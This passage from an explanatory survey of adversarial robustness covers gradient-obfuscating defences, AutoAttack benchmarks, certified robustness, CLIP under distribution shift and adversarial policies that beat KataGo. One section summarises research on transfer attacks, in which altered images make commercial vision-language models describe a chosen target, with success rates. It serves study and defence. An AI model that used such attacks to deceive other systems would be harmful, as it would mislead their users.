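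### Defences that hid the gradient

Many researchers tried defences that needed less computation, such as cleaning up the image before classifying it or adding randomness to the network. Several appeared to work because PGD failed against them. But PGD follows the gradient, so it can fail either because no misclassified image is nearby or because the gradient does not lead to one.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. Seven hid the gradient. Their new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partly, while staying within the perturbation limits the defenders had set.

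Thermometer encoding shows how this happens. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each threshold the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.68 becomes 1111110000, and so does every other value above 0.6 and up to 0.7. A tiny change to the pixel therefore doesn't change the code, so the slope is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise 0.68 to 0.71, which adds a seventh 1, and the decision boundary is as close as it was without the encoding.

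Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding when running the network forwards, but replaced its steps with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. These approximate gradients were good enough to guide the attack. For defences that transform the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random transformations.

| Defence | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack |
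|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which moves images towards more typical ones | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial training alone | 46% | 47% |

All the figures except those for ImageNet are for CIFAR-10, and all were measured with perturbations limited to about 8/255. Adversarial training remained effective, but adding thermometer encoding to it made the network less robust, because the network had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to withstand a stronger one.

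Some of the original results contained warning signs. The network that combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training scored 80 percent against attackers who could inspect it, but only 67 percent on adversarial images made for a different network. Being able to inspect a network should never make an attack weaker, so the first attack must have been failing for some reason other than the network's robustness. It is equally suspicious if one large step beats many small ones, if random search succeeds where the gradient fails, or if an attacker allowed to change the image by any amount cannot fool the network every time.

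### Why a measured score is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly whatever allowed change an attacker makes. Researchers can test only some of those changes. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on that image, but if every attack fails, an untested change might still cause an error. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, apart from chance variation in the choice of test images, and a better attack can only lower it.

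*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which makes it harder to overestimate a network's robustness by accident. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, an attack that looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the decision boundary, and an attack that tries random square patches without using gradients. The settings are the same for every network, so evaluators can't weaken the attacks by tuning them badly. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. For example, if each attack fails on 60 out of 100 images, but only 50 images withstand all four, the robust accuracy is 50 percent.

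RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack. It also accepts attacks designed for a particular defence, and it ranks each network by its lowest measured robust accuracy. One entry's robust accuracy fell from 71.28 percent under AutoAttack to 64.20 percent when the testers added adversarial images made for a related network.

The highest AutoAttack score on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard was also too high. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists MeanSparse as the most robust model, with 75.28 percent robust accuracy and 93.6 percent clean accuracy at a budget of 8/255. MeanSparse takes an adversarially trained network and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in its activations. An attack using approximate gradients, the technique that had defeated thermometer encoding, cut its score to 73.10 percent, slightly below the underlying network's 73.71 percent. Most of the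 apparent gain therefore probably came from making the gradient less useful to the attack.

| Network on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Lowest measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| The network underlying MeanSparse | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |

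A vision transformer has since done better than the leaderboard's top network, though it is not on the leaderboard itself. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97 percent accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76 percent on clean images.

Progress has been slower on harder tasks. The most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's tables has 62.12 percent robust accuracy and 78.80 percent clean accuracy, at half the perturbation budget (4/255). The most robust model on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, has 44.78 percent robust accuracy and 75.13 percent clean accuracy at 8/255. Both models use MeanSparse, and the stronger test cut the CIFAR-100 model's robust accuracy to 42.25 percent, so the ImageNet model's may be too high as well.

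### Overfitting to the sample and to the attack

Adversarial training overfits more readily than ordinary training. Accuracy on new attacked images often peaks partway through training and then declines, while accuracy on the attacked training images keeps improving. Researchers call this robust overfitting. To limit it, they commonly set aside some training images, attack them after each pass through the data, and keep the weights that classify them most accurately. Softer labels, which give the correct class slightly less than the full probability, can also help. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* that all-or-nothing labels often lead to robust overfitting.

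More data helps most. Wu's group trained the same transformer on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 photographs and images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures. With real photographs alone, the network's clean accuracy was 77.2 percent and its robust accuracy against 40 steps of PGD was 56.9 percent. With nine generated images for every real one, these rose to 94.4 and 73.8 percent. The researchers did not need to stop training early.

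A different failure, catastrophic overfitting, can occur when developers save time by training with a single-step attack. The network overfits to that attack, learning to withstand it without becoming robust. The loss curves around each training image so that its gradient there points towards harmless changes, and the network's accuracy under PGD collapses. Mądry's group saw this when it allowed large perturbations.

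Training against a 10-step attack takes about nine times as much compute per step, so a reliable faster method would be useful. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapses in about half of its runs on CIFAR-10. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and the networks averaged 50.45 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. The only method that did better in that comparison used a many-step attack and several times as much compute.

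### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Research papers rarely report how much a defence reduces clean accuracy. Bunzel calculated this reduction for all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench leaderboards. The average reductions below are in percentage points.

| Benchmark and budget | Models | Average clean accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to the same architecture |
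|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because many of the best ordinary models use newer designs and much more data. It covers only the 90 models for which Bunzel found a published score for exactly the same architecture. Those scores come from different training recipes, so even this column does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. The averages also include many old models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 average 93.7 percent clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model.

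In 2019 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued that some of this loss is unavoidable. In their example, the label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature matches it 95 percent of the time. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. One weak feature alone barely predicts the label. But when all 10,000 are added together, the label contributes +300 or −300 and the noise has a standard deviation of only 100, so the sign of the sum matches the label 99.9 percent of the time.

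An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 turns each 0.03 into −0.03. The weak features then look exactly as they would for the opposite label, and the sum is wrong 99.9 percent of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95 percent of the time with or without the attack.

No classifier can have the best of both. Consider an input whose strong feature indicates +1 and whose weak features indicate −1. Without an attacker, the label is almost certainly −1, and the strong feature is one of the 5 percent that are wrong. With an attacker, the same input usually comes from an example labelled +1. A classifier has to give one answer, and whichever it gives will be wrong in one of the two situations. If the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and the clean accuracy is $1-\delta$, then

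$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For $p = 0.95$ and a clean accuracy of 99 percent, the robust accuracy is at most 19 percent. More data would not raise this limit, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy is in the distribution.

Wu's experiment is the best evidence against the view that an unavoidable conflict between clean and robust accuracy explains most of the loss in accuracy, because adding data raised both by 17 points. Much of the loss on CIFAR-10 evidently came from having too few examples, as we would expect from the theory of Schmidt's group. Wu's best transformer even has higher clean accuracy than the ordinary network on the leaderboard, although ordinary training with the same design and generated images might score higher still.

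The two arguments are compatible. In an experiment by Ilyas's group, networks learned from deliberately mislabelled images, which indicates that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label and that an attacker can reverse. A robust network can't rely on these patterns, so it loses whatever accuracy they add. The generated images suggest that little accuracy is lost this way on CIFAR-10.

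### Would more computing power be enough?

The leaderboard's first-placed network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained hundreds of networks on CIFAR-10, varying the size of the network, the number of generated images and the quality of those images. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from these quantities. For perfect generated images it is

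$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ does not. When the generated images are poorer, $B$ and $E$ take different values and the loss is higher.

The law also gives the most efficient balance between network size and dataset size for a fixed amount of computation. With ten times as much computation, the network should be about 3.0 times as large and the dataset about 3.3 times as large. By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too big for its data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation on more images, beat it by almost one percentage point.

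But further gains take far more computation. The fitted value of $E$ is 0.48, and the law predicts a loss of 0.53 after $10^{25}$ operations, thousands of times more than the top-ranked network used. In terms of accuracy, the curve levels off near 90 percent. Bartoldson's group estimate that human performance is also about 90 percent, and that matching it would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the kind current in 2024.

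This extrapolates the law over many orders of magnitude, for one family of convolutional networks and one training method. It is good evidence that making the same networks bigger will not solve the problem, but much weaker evidence about other designs or more efficient training methods, both of which the researchers call for.

To find out why accuracy levels off, the researchers looked at the 2,629 attacked test images, out of 10,000, that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can also interpret images, classified them. If people would get all the other images right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set is 90.46 percent. The researchers judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed their labelled class. In 39 percent of these, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people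 made the same mistake as the network.

An attack on a fragile network usually leaves the picture looking the same, but a robust network responds more to what people see, so an attack on it has to change what people see. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels square, so changing each color value by up to 8 brightness levels can substantially alter how a blurry animal looks. If people no longer see the original animal, the original label is wrong, and a network that still gives that label should not be counted as correct. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49 percent, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46 percent.

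The agreement between the two 90 percent figures is weaker evidence than it looks. The attacks targeted the network, and an attack designed for a particular person might fool that person more often. The participants were three members of the research team, a small and unrepresentative sample. They also made some mistakes on the unaltered images, which were unusually hard, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. Still, the individual pictures are convincing enough to establish that 100 percent is the wrong target at this budget.

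### Guarantees instead of attacks

A certificate is a proof that no change to a particular image within a stated budget can alter a network's answer. The share of test images that a network classifies correctly with such a proof is a lower bound on its robust accuracy, and the share it still classifies correctly under attack is an upper bound. One small network on RobustBench was trained with a method that allows such proofs. On the CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, its lower bound is 32.24 percent and its upper bound, from AutoAttack, is 32.64 percent, so its true robust accuracy on those images is known to within half a point. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73 percent.

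Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues developed in its current form in 2019, can produce certificates for networks of any design. It turns an ordinary classifier into a smoothed one by adding random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifying each copy and taking the most common answer. Suppose that the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and that at least a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, more than half, get the answer "cat". The smoothed classifier's answer then stays "cat" after any change with an L2 norm smaller than

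$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The same formula gave the distance from a photograph to a flat boundary in the last section. The proof shows that the share of "cat" answers falls fastest when the boundary is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change. In that case, moving the image by a distance $r$ lowers the share from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half until $r$ reaches $R$.

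Suppose $\sigma = 0.25$ and the classifier answers "cat" for 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies. With 99.9 percent confidence, the true share is at least 98.9 percent. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.989)$ is about 2.29, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.29, or about 0.57. No change with a smaller L2 norm can alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses.

Such a guarantee is hard to extend to the benchmark's budget of 8 brightness levels per value. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount, an L2 radius of 0.57 covers only about 2.6 levels per value. Covering every change of up to 8 levels would take a radius of 1.74, but with $\sigma = 0.25$ the certified radius would be only about 0.95 even if the classifier gave the same answer for all 100,000 noisy copies. More noise could extend the radius, but $\sigma$ is already a quarter of the range from black to white,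 and stronger noise hides details that the classifier needs. For a colour image 224 pixels square, a radius of 0.57 covers less than half a brightness level per value.

The method is also slow, since each certificate in this example requires 100,000 runs of the network. The proof establishes only that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same under small changes to the image, so it can certify a wrong answer. It doesn't cover larger changes in pixel values, such as those caused by shifting a detailed photograph by one pixel.

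## Do larger and more capable models fail less?

Every defence in the last section needs special training or extra computation. Developers could do without many of them if ordinary networks became robust just by growing and learning from more data. Larger and more varied training sets have made models much better at handling natural shifts, but attackers can still fool current models with small changes to the input. Even a program that plays Go far better than any person can lose to a weak opponent trained to exploit its flaws.

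### CLIP on the shifted ImageNet tests

For several years, researchers found no training technique that clearly reduced the accuracy ImageNet classifiers lost on newly collected photographs. In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP clearly reduced this drop. It was trained on 400 million web images and their accompanying text instead of class labels. One network turns images into vectors, and another turns captions into vectors. Training with a contrastive loss makes the vectors similar for an image and its own caption, and different for mismatched images and captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a cow", and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on ImageNet's labelled images.

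A more accurate model usually does better on shifted images too, so a fair comparison has to allow for ordinary accuracy. Taori's group did this with a measure called effective robustness. If $\beta$ is the curve that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy for standard ImageNet models, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

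For the rebuilt ImageNet test set, the line that Recht's group fitted predicts 63 percent accuracy for a model that scores 75 percent on the original. CLIP models lose only about 6 points on that set instead of 12, so one that scored 75 percent on the original would score about 69 percent and have an effective robustness of 6 points. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, tested zero-shot CLIP models on seven naturally shifted test sets and reported that they closed up to 75 percent of the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) advises some caution because OpenAI has not released the training images, and outsiders have to trust the company's own check that these did not include too many of the test images.

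CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in at least five ways: the number of training images, their variety, the captions, the use of sentences as class names, and the contrastive loss. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of these differences. They used earlier experiments to rule out the number of images. In those experiments, training on a random part of the same dataset lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

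To isolate the effect of the captions, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags from Flickr for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. The text included the class name for 94 percent of these images. This let them train the same image network on the same photographs, either with captions and CLIP's loss or with ordinary class labels. The caption-trained models roughly followed the line for standard ImageNet models, so the captions added no effective robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise reports that such models typically lose more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on shifted test sets.

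Fang's group also did the reverse, taking 15 million captioned photographs from a more varied collection and discarding nearly all of the text. They trained a network first on the images alone and then on class labels, which they assigned wherever a caption contained a class name. The network became about as accurate as a CLIP model trained on the same collection, without using a language model. Across all their experiments, only changing the training distribution produced large gains in effective robustness. Captions helped indirectly by letting developers use a wide variety of images without paying people to label them consistently.

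The caption experiment is limited because its best caption-trained model reached only 31.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet, so captions might still help at CLIP's scale. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question. But, consistent with Fang's results, *Interpreting CLIP* found that fine-tuning a robust CLIP model on ImageNet makes it less robust, although the model keeps part of its advantage.

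If the variety of its training data is the cause, CLIP probably handles sketches and odd camera angles well because it has learned from many of them. The test images are then more familiar to CLIP than to an ImageNet classifier, and CLIP may be no better with truly unfamiliar images. Consistent with this explanation, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found CLIP no more robust than standard ImageNet models to artificial noise, blur and similar damage, which may be rarer on the web than sketches.

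### What is outside a web-scale training set?

If all the cows in a training set stand on grass, a cow on a beach is clearly unfamiliar. It is hard to say what is unfamiliar to a model trained on billions of web images, because developers often keep the data secret and nobody could look through it all anyway. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that training also has several stages, each with its own distribution. A programming request in an unusual format may resemble the text of the first stage but not the sample instructions of a later one. The model might then fail to follow the request despite having learned the answer.

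Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, built a test for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Instead of searching for rare objects, they looked for common objects that an image supports only weakly. The object might have little to do with the main scene, or it might have an unusual form. They measure support with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often an image $x$ and a description $c$ occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

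$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,c) = \log\frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}$$

Suppose "cup" is the right description for one image in a thousand. If a close-up raises its probability to one half, the ratio is 500 and the PMI is 6.2. If a half-hidden cup in a street scene raises it only to two in a thousand, the PMI is 0.7. Nobody knows these probabilities for real photographs, but in theory the score of a well-trained contrastive model such as CLIP rises and falls with the PMI.

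Lin's group therefore used several contrastive models to score the labelled objects in a public image collection. Objects that all the models flagged as weakly supported became the hard items, and those that only some flagged became the simple ones. After human checks and random subsampling, the benchmark had about 18,000 hard and 22,000 simple yes-or-no items. All ten vision-language models tested, some open and some closed, did notably worse on these items than on ordinary ones, even though the objects belonged to common categories.

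Part of that drop comes from how the researchers chose the items. Many vision-language models contain an image encoder (the part that turns a picture into vectors) trained the same way as CLIP, so objects that several CLIP-like models handle badly will tend to be hard for them too. Some half-hidden objects would also be hard for people. The benchmark is good evidence that current models overlook common objects in unusual places and forms, but weaker evidence about distribution shift, because outsiders can't check what data the closed models were trained on.

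### More data or larger networks?

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The tests changed colours at random, laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over the pictures, manipulated objects, and added noise and blur. They also included paintings and other artistic versions of the ImageNet classes. None of these attacks was computed from a model's gradients or had a set limit on the size of the change, so most of them resemble ordinary damage more than the ostrich pictures.

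The researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. For a model trained on $D$ images, the average rate in percent roughly followed

$$\text{success rate} \approx 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} D$$

Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers this from 36 to 23 percent. But developers usually train larger networks on more data, so this trend gives the data some of the credit for network size. A joint fit with the number of parameters $N$ separates the two:

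$$\text{success rate} \approx 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10} D - 12.53\,\log_{10} N$$

The whole range of dataset sizes now accounts for only 2 points, while going from 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters accounts for 27. This is another reason to doubt that having too many parameters makes networks fragile. But the 36 models also differ in design, training method and image quality, so we cannot tell from the fit how much enlarging any one network would improve it.

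Several models depart from the trend. The most robust, DINOv2-G, had a success rate of 10.3 percent after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Two of the SigLIP models nearly matched it, but they trained on about 155 times as many images. Most CLIP models did worse than the size of their training sets would predict. Zimmerli's group attributes this to poor data quality, though a given CLIP design almost always improved with a larger dataset. A Swin transformer trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million images came close to models trained on far more data. Together with Fang's results, these exceptions suggest that the choice of images matters more than their number.

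People still did better than all of the models. Six participants sorted pictures into ten classes under the strongest geometric pattern and stayed above 93 percent accuracy even when it was most opaque. At that opacity, the best models misclassified about 13 percent of the images that people got right. An ordinary ResNet-50 did far worse, but came close to human accuracy after training on pictures with similar patterns. The improvement carried over to patterns with new shapes but not to those with new colours.

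### Does the ostrich trick still work?

The 2013 attack used AlexNet's own gradients. Outsiders cannot compute gradients for commercial models such as GPT-5, but they can attack open image encoders and hope that the altered image also fools the commercial model. For example, an attacker can adjust the pixels of a panda picture until several open encoders give it vectors similar to those of a chosen dog photograph. If the commercial model's encoder responds to similar patterns, its language model receives vectors similar to those for a dog and describes a dog.

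Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, attacked eight open encoders at once. To decide where to concentrate the changes to each image, they covered parts of it with grey squares and recorded how a model's description changed. In one version, an open model supplied these descriptions, so the commercial model was not used until the final test. In the other, they queried the commercial model itself 121 times per image.

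The test used 100 random pairs of pictures and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16 levels out of 255. An attack succeeded if another language model, GPT-4o, rated the similarity between the descriptions of the altered picture and the target at 0.3 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 levels, no questions to the model | 93% | 81% | 64% |
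| 16 levels, 121 questions | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| The same, but similarity of at least 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 8 levels, 121 questions | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 4 levels, 121 questions | 26% | 11% | 1% |

The threshold of 0.3 is probably not too lenient, because three people who did not know the scores reached almost the same totals for the first row (92, 79 and 62 percent). The results at the stricter threshold show that the models often picked up the general content of the target without its details. Letting a model reason before answering helped little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking still failed on 60 percent of the pictures made without questions.

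Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 pictures to the three companies' chat websites, where their screenshots show GPT-5.5 instead of GPT-5. All three models described an altered picture of a panda as a dog and an altered picture of a pizza as elephants. The attack succeeded 92 percent of the time overall. Because the researchers had selected these pictures, the 79 percent average for random pairs, in the first row of the table, is the better estimate of how often the attack works.

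So the attack still works, but with larger changes than in 2013. The typical change per pixel value was about 8 levels, compared with 1.7 in the ostrich pictures. Changes of that size can be visible in smooth areas such as a clear sky. When changes were limited to 4 levels, the attack mostly failed. But the attackers of the commercial models had to work without gradients, so this does not prove that those models are more robust than AlexNet. Someone with access to the weights might need much smaller changes.

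Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Grounding-Driven Attack* that transfer can fail at two points. The change to the image may not affect the second model's encoder, or it may affect the encoder without altering what the language model writes. They compared the fifth of each image that mattered most to a CLIP encoder with the fifth that mattered most to LLaVA, an open vision-language model. The overlap was 11 percent of the total area they covered, which is what two random choices would give. When they instead used the regions most relevant to a caption of the image, the overlap doubled to 22 percent. Attacks that concentrate on such regions transfer better.

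This may explain why a model can appear robust until someone improves the attack. Two earlier methods fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6 on only 9 and 20 percent of the same pairs, although they did about as well as the new attack on GPT-5. The new attack's success rate on Claude fell from 70 to 19 percent without the step that chose where to put the changes.

Some open models resist attacks on their own encoders. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tried to make four open models describe a randomly chosen target picture. Changes of up to about 13 levels succeeded on 41 percent of pictures for Granite-Vision, 26 percent for FastVLM, 9 percent for Qwen2.5-VL and 2 percent for Phi-3.5-Vision.

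Phi's low rate may understate its vulnerability, however, because the search evidently did not find the best attack. When the attackers could change each value four times as much, their success on Phi fell slightly, to 1.6 percent, even though the larger limit allowed every change that the smaller one did. Phi was also no more stable than the others when any wrong description counted as a success. Such attacks succeeded on at least 93 percent of pictures for all four models. That figure may include some harmless differences in emphasis, because a small language model checked whether two one-sentence descriptions differed in content. Even so, making a model give any wrong description is evidently much easier than making it give a chosen one.

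### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

Vision models still make mistakes that people would not, so they may be fragile because they are not yet good enough. Researchers can test this in the board game Go, where the best programs play far better than any human. An attacker in Go can only make legal moves, and a player does not have to play worse in ordinary games to become harder to exploit.

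Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move, and about 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

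The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights or gradients. It started from random weights and played weak early versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones with more search.

The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early under the computer scoring rules. A hand-written rule about when to pass stopped this completely. A new adversary, trained against the corrected program, exploits a more serious weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent until just before the capture.

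This adversary won 97 percent of its games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, and its training used about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's. More search made KataGo lose less often, but at ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. Human amateurs can beat the adversary because it otherwise plays badly.

Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A Go expert on the research team learned the adversary's method from its game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to win.

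KataGo's developer then had a small share of its training games start from positions with such rings. The old adversary soon won almost no games, but its win rate recovered after Wang's group trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, because the developer had suggested that convolutional networks judge groups of stones too locally.

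| Defence | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions, to May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | New attack without rings | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, to May 2024 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | From the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
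| Nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence that included retraining worked against the attacks used in training and failed against a new one. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring that changed its size or the arrangement of stones inside it. People find all of these about equally easy to defend against, so KataGo had evidently learned to defend against particular rings but not against rings in general. The attack without rings exploits a rule against repeating positions. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rule then stops it from capturing one back.

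The transformer also lost, so convolutional networks are probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program that plays only copies of itself may seldom encounter large rings, because neither side has a reason to build them. If they are right, KataGo fails for the same reason as an image classifier whose training images show cows only on grass. Self-play can generate any number of new games, but nearly all of them come from the same narrow distribution.

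The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary often beat the KataGo program from the nine rounds when KataGo used 512 visits, but its win rate levelled off at 4 percent when KataGo used 4,096. Tseng's group also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. The researchers therefore think a faster way to generate varied attacks might eventually make a Go program robust.

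## What follows for people who train or supervise networks?

Anyone who relies on a network needs to know how often it will fail. Testing can estimate this only for inputs like those tested, and the number of tests required grows quickly as the acceptable failure rate falls.

### How many tests a low failure rate takes

Suppose that a network fails on a share $p$ of inputs and that we test it on $n$ independent ones. The probability of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$. When $pn = 3$, this is about 5 percent. If $n$ tests produce no failures, we can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that

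$$p \le \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is the earlier bound for a perfect test score, $\ln(1/\delta)/m$, with $\delta = 0.05$. To support a claim of at most one failure in a million, a developer needs about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the number rises to about 4.7 million.

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares the error rates of image classifiers with the failure rates that safety standards allow. Aviation standards allow roughly one failure per thousand hours in the least critical systems and one per billion hours in the most critical. The best ImageNet classifiers of the time mislabeled more than one image in a hundred. If every wrong label counts as a failure, a classifier that processes ten images a second needs an accuracy of 99.999997 percent to meet even the weakest aviation standard. By the rule of three,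 demonstrating this accuracy would take 108 million images without a mistake, or 3,000 hours of operation. Demonstrating that a classifier meets the strictest standard would take three billion hours, about 340,000 years. Successive video frames show nearly the same scene, so they are not independent tests.

Engineers often build a reliable system from less reliable parts. Lohn notes that car makers can meet the highest automotive safety level with two components of a lower level if the components are independent. If two networks each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both fail on the same input once in a million. But networks with similar training tend to share weaknesses, as the transfer of adversarial examples shows. If the second network fails on a tenth of the inputs where the first one fails, both fail on one input in ten thousand.

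The rule of three also assumes that the tests and the later inputs come from the same distribution. Suppose a camera system always fails in heavy snow, which appears in one in ten million of the scenes it was built and tested for. Three million random test scenes have a 74 percent chance of containing no heavy snow, so the system will probably pass. If its owner then moves somewhere with heavy snow in one scene in a hundred, the failure rate is 1 percent, ten thousand times the upper limit the test seemed to establish.

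If no input is more than $w$ times as likely under a new distribution $Q$ as under the test distribution, the failure rate under $Q$ is at most $w$ times the rate under the test distribution. In the snow example $w$ is 100,000, so a bound of one in a million becomes one in ten. If $Q$ produces inputs that the test distribution never produces, no value of $w$ is large enough, and this bound does not apply.

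Even a true failure rate of one in a million offers little protection against an attacker who chooses the inputs. By the same arithmetic as before, three million random tries give the attacker a 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure. An attacker who can follow gradients or train against the system, as in the attacks on KataGo, doesn't have to rely on random tries.

Lohn considers "brittle" a misleading word for deep networks. In his experiments, accuracy fell gradually as inputs became less familiar, sometimes at a rate comparable to people's. Developers therefore have reason to measure accuracy at several distances from the training data. However, a network whose average accuracy falls gradually can still fail on inputs that someone has chosen to cause errors.

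### Confidence, abstention and handing over

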